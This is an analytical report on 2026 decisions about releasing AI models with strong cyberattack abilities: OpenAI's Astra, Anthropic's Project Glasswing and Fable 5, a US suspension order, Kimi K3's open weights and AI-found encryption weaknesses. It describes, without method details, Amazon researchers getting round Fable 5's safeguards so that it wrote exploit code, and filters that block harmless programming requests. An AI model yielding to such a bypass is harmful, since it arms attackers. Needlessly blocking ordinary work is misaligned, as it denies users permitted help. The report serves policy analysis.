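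Astra, a later OpenAI model, strained the framework further. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

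Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections. Axios reported that trusted testers would be the first to get its most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI had given the model its highest danger rating to date and used that rating to decide which safeguards it needed, but still released it. Astra was better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to sell to the public five months earlier.

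Outsiders could test the released model, but only with its safeguards on. The decision to release Astra depended mostly on how well those safeguards would hold against a patient attacker, which outsiders could not easily test.

### Fifty partners, then two hundred

Anthropic had fewer safeguards in April and said they were not yet good enough for a general release of Mythos Preview. Apart from AISI, few outsiders could check how dangerous the model was.

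Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Partners can spend the credits on writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the 25-to-1 ratio of credits to donations still looks wrong in hindsight. Anthropic had far more flaws to report than volunteer maintainers had time to handle.

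On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* lists NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the members.

Each new partner also gives intruders another way in. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions the investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which began when the programme was still small. If each partner had an independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Partners use the model on servers run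 by Anthropic or cloud companies, so they hold no copy for an intruder to steal, and Anthropic can shut out any intruder it notices.

### Fairness to those left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand of these were Anthropic's partners.

The best argument for choosing so few organisations is that one search for vulnerabilities by a vendor can protect everyone who uses its software. Anthropic's preference for organisations whose failure would affect the most people follows this logic.

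That argument does not cover software that organisations write for themselves, or organisations that install patches late. Published patches can even leave late installers worse off. These organisations had no say in a programme that could increase their risk, while most of the partners who received the model were already better equipped to protect themselves.

Restricting access also raises a question of competition. The launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products. Their rivals outside the programme had to use weaker models until Anthropic or another developer offered an equal one. To be fair to them, a company could publish its criteria, let anyone apply and give reasons for refusing. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work. In October it moved closer to OpenAI's approach with a three-tier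 access programme, to which qualifying security professionals can apply.

Other critics, such as Tom's Hardware, complained that the restriction was a sales pitch. The programme's free credits did work partly as a trial for some of the world's largest buyers of software, because partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote after the credits ran out. But the restriction could be justified even if it was also good publicity. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, and outside tests later confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits.

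On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to the general public. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic meant that no developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but deliberately imprecise, and they blocked many harmless requests. Even so, a reader of the 2 June announcement would not have expected a general release a week later.

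### Why GPT-5.5 is not a control group

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced its restriction. One strong model was then available to a few users and another to everyone, but this was not a proper experiment, and the lack of a catastrophe does not show that the restriction was unnecessary.

The release of GPT-5.5 is limited evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released a stronger model without adequate safeguards, which is what critics of Project Glasswing wanted to know. This is partly because the models differed. The Decoder described GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as roughly level with Mythos on attack benchmarks, but *ExploitBench* found a wide gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at turning browser flaws into exploits. The public version of GPT-5.5 was also released with safeguards, so its release is evidence about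 a somewhat weaker model that had them.

The two releases also affected each other. Firefox users who installed the fixes that Mythos Preview made possible were safer from anyone misusing GPT-5.5. If attacks with GPT-5.5 were rare, Project Glasswing may be part of the reason. Some of the fixes credited to Project Glasswing may have come from defenders using GPT-5.5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a closer comparison because they are the same model, released to the public with filters and to vetted users with fewer filters. By August, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on either, so nobody can say which method works better. The US government also interrupted the comparison after three days.

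### The June order

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. The researchers had got the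 model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code.

Anthropic replied that the result added no capability. It said that in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried on the single exploit demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anyone with the Amazon report and ordinary accounts could have checked this within days, so it was much easier to test than Anthropic's claims in April. But nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary.

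Officials may instead have worried that the safeguards were weak and that a worse bypass would follow. Even a bypass that reveals nothing dangerous can be a sign of this, but how strong a sign depends on how often sound safeguards have minor gaps. Suppose officials thought there was a 10% chance of a serious gap, and that testers would quickly find a minor gap in 90% of cases with a serious gap and 60% of cases without one. Finding a minor gap would then raise the chance of a serious one only to about 14%. If the 60% figure were 10% instead, it would raise the chance to 50%.

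Anthropic's position fits the lower figure better. It had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a bypass that unlocked a wide range of abilities. The company argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling it. That is a fair objection to the standard of proof, but it does not show that the government had no other evidence.

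Project Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 as well. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through the programme earlier that month. The order did not apply to Anthropic's older models, so defenders who still had Mythos Preview could fall back on it. They lost Mythos 5's improvements over Mythos Preview and the time they spent changing tools.

A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards seems a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from these firms, because Anthropic had already removed some of Mythos 5's safeguards and relied on vetting its users instead. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the ban on Fable 5. Officials were evidently more willing to give selected users a less guarded model than to rely on filters to make a model safe for the public. Partners abroad had to wait longer, even though a flaw in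 a foreign supplier's software can endanger American users too.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

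The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If weaker models can do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, blocking it protects almost nobody and interrupts programmers every day. The government's intervention may have been more useful in pushing Anthropic to agree to earlier government testing and to start work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on the first of these, though a company should not be the only one to score bypasses of its own model.

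*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for vetting new models. Capacity reports that Anthropic and OpenAI asked the administration to make the process formal instead of deciding case by case. OpenAI had little reason to defend a rival's product, so its request suggests it feared the same treatment.

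### Kimi K3 and a release nobody can recall

In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own servers eleven days before its promised deadline for publishing the weights. This gave outsiders time to test the model before the decision to publish became final. AISI and CAISI did so and showed that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks.

Nobody outside Moonshot had the power to act on a bad result. The company is Chinese, so Washington could not have used the kind of order it had sent to Anthropic. The burden was on critics to persuade Moonshot that the release was unsafe.

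Everyone with enough computing power gained access to Kimi K3, and no existing user lost access. The June order had just shown that a hospital or government outside the United States could lose its American model on a Friday evening because of a dispute in which it had no part. If it runs its own copy of Kimi K3, no government can switch that copy off.

When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a filter on its servers that applied to every user at once. Moonshot cannot add a filter to copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. This matters less than it might, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the first place.

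The July assessment also measured only what Kimi K3 could do with the software available then. For as long as copies of the model exist, people can build better software around it and train it further on examples of attacks. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to estimate the most anyone will ever be able to do with the model, which no test before release can measure.

Kimi K3 is weaker than closed models, which is still a reasonable argument for releasing it. Attackers could already use GPT-5.5 or a stolen account, so the open model probably added less harm than an open copy of Mythos Preview would have. This argument gets weaker with each generation of models. Z.ai decided in August to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which suggests that at least one other Chinese developer had begun to take the problem seriously.

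### Weaknesses in encryption

Developers can usually patch software flaws, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption may force everyone to replace the method. Anthropic raised this possibility in July 2026, when it described two attacks that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview for about $100,000 each. One attack, on the proposed signature scheme HAWK, reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme from the American standards competition the day after publication.

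The other attack worked only on a form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had been weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Specialists could run the HAWK attack to see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack was far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic asked at the time what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

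*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This claim is unusually hard to test because the only conclusive test is to spend the money and build the attack.

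The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request as of 4 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

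While these findings stayed secret, a less dangerous one caused a panic. In November Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers some papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several encryption standards meant to resist future quantum computers ("post-quantum" standards). Rumours spread that someone had broken the internet's encryption. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title. People can hash guesses at a short phrase until one matches, which isn't practical for a long report.

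Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The main attack needed a quantum computer and was much slower than known methods at the key sizes people use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of more than twenty cryptographers reviewed the work and found no practical break of any standard in use. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the panic on the weeks of secrecy. Knodel mostly blames the people who speculated instead of waiting for the papers. Both criticisms are easier to make after the review, because before it nobody could be sure how far the attack would extend.

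On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts were confused by the warning and a same-day assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to ease concern by saying that the weaknesses they had separately found did not affect the post-quantum standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They did not mention a pause. Khaleej Times read the statement as apparently confirming that their tests were continuing.

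The only public outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes him as saying that there had been a new and "valid" discovery. His remark makes it unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood their results, but it does not show whether his staff checked the mathematics themselves or which systems are at risk.

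### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so if careful researchers paused, others could still find the same weakness.

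Her company sells encryption products, as the article discloses, and the joint statement cites her argument in support of two companies that wanted to keep working. Neither fact makes her argument wrong. Its main gap is that it doesn't account for theft. If a foreign agency would need five years to find the weakness alone but could steal the American work in one, further research in America might bring the danger sooner. The NSA's reported request addresses this risk by reducing the number of people who know.

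Once defenders know that a security method is weak, they can start replacing it. A more efficient attack on the same method then helps them little, but it helps attackers a great deal. Pausing work on improving known attacks would therefore harm defenders less than pausing the search for new weaknesses.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest for the replacements. Anthropic's November papers lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices on which two of the main post-quantum standards rely, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Engineers need that information to choose an encryption method that has to last for decades. If researchers had stopped, the world might have moved to the new standards faster but known less about whether they were sound. The cryptographers who reviewed the papers asked AI companies to also report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort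 the companies had spent on each.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without announcing it. Such decisions may be sensible, but defenders cannot object to going without models they don't know exist. The decisions described here are therefore only the ones that became public.

### Reversibility, proof and time

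The five decisions differ in ways that have little to do with how dangerous each model was.

| Decision | Could anyone undo it? | Who had to prove their case? | When could outsiders test the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards | Yes, at any time | OpenAI, to itself | From launch, with the safeguards on |
| Project Glasswing | Yes, by widening access | Defenders who wanted access | Soon for the model's ability, months later for most of the flaws |
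| The June order | Yes, after 18 days | Anthropic | Within days, by using other models |
| Kimi K3's weights | No | Anyone who objected | Within a week of launch |
| The request for a pause | Yes, but nobody could undo publication of the methods | The companies, to the government | Not yet, outside governments and the companies |

Moonshot did not have to justify its release to anyone, although it was the only release that nobody could undo. Anthropic had to defend a model that it could switch off within hours, and it did switch the model off that quickly. It would make more sense to require the strongest evidence before an irreversible release and accept weaker evidence for a model that the developer can withdraw. No government could apply that rule worldwide in 2026, because each has authority over only some of the developers.

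How soon a claim can be tested should affect how long a restriction lasts. The June dispute was over whether other models could do the same thing, which a few engineers could have settled in a weekend. Officials could have limited the order to ten days unless tests confirmed the danger, and let vetted users keep Mythos 5 in the meantime. That could have prevented most of the harm to defenders. A short deadline would have been useless in April, because much of the evidence consisted of flaws that maintainers needed months to patch.

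Outsiders may have to wait to check the encryption findings until most of the internet has changed its encryption methods, which will take years. Banks and governments can make the most important decision, whether to move to the new standards early, without that check. They have good reason to move early even if the companies have overstated what their models found, because a large quantum computer would break the same older systems that the NSA wants replaced, and spies can record encrypted messages now to read them later.
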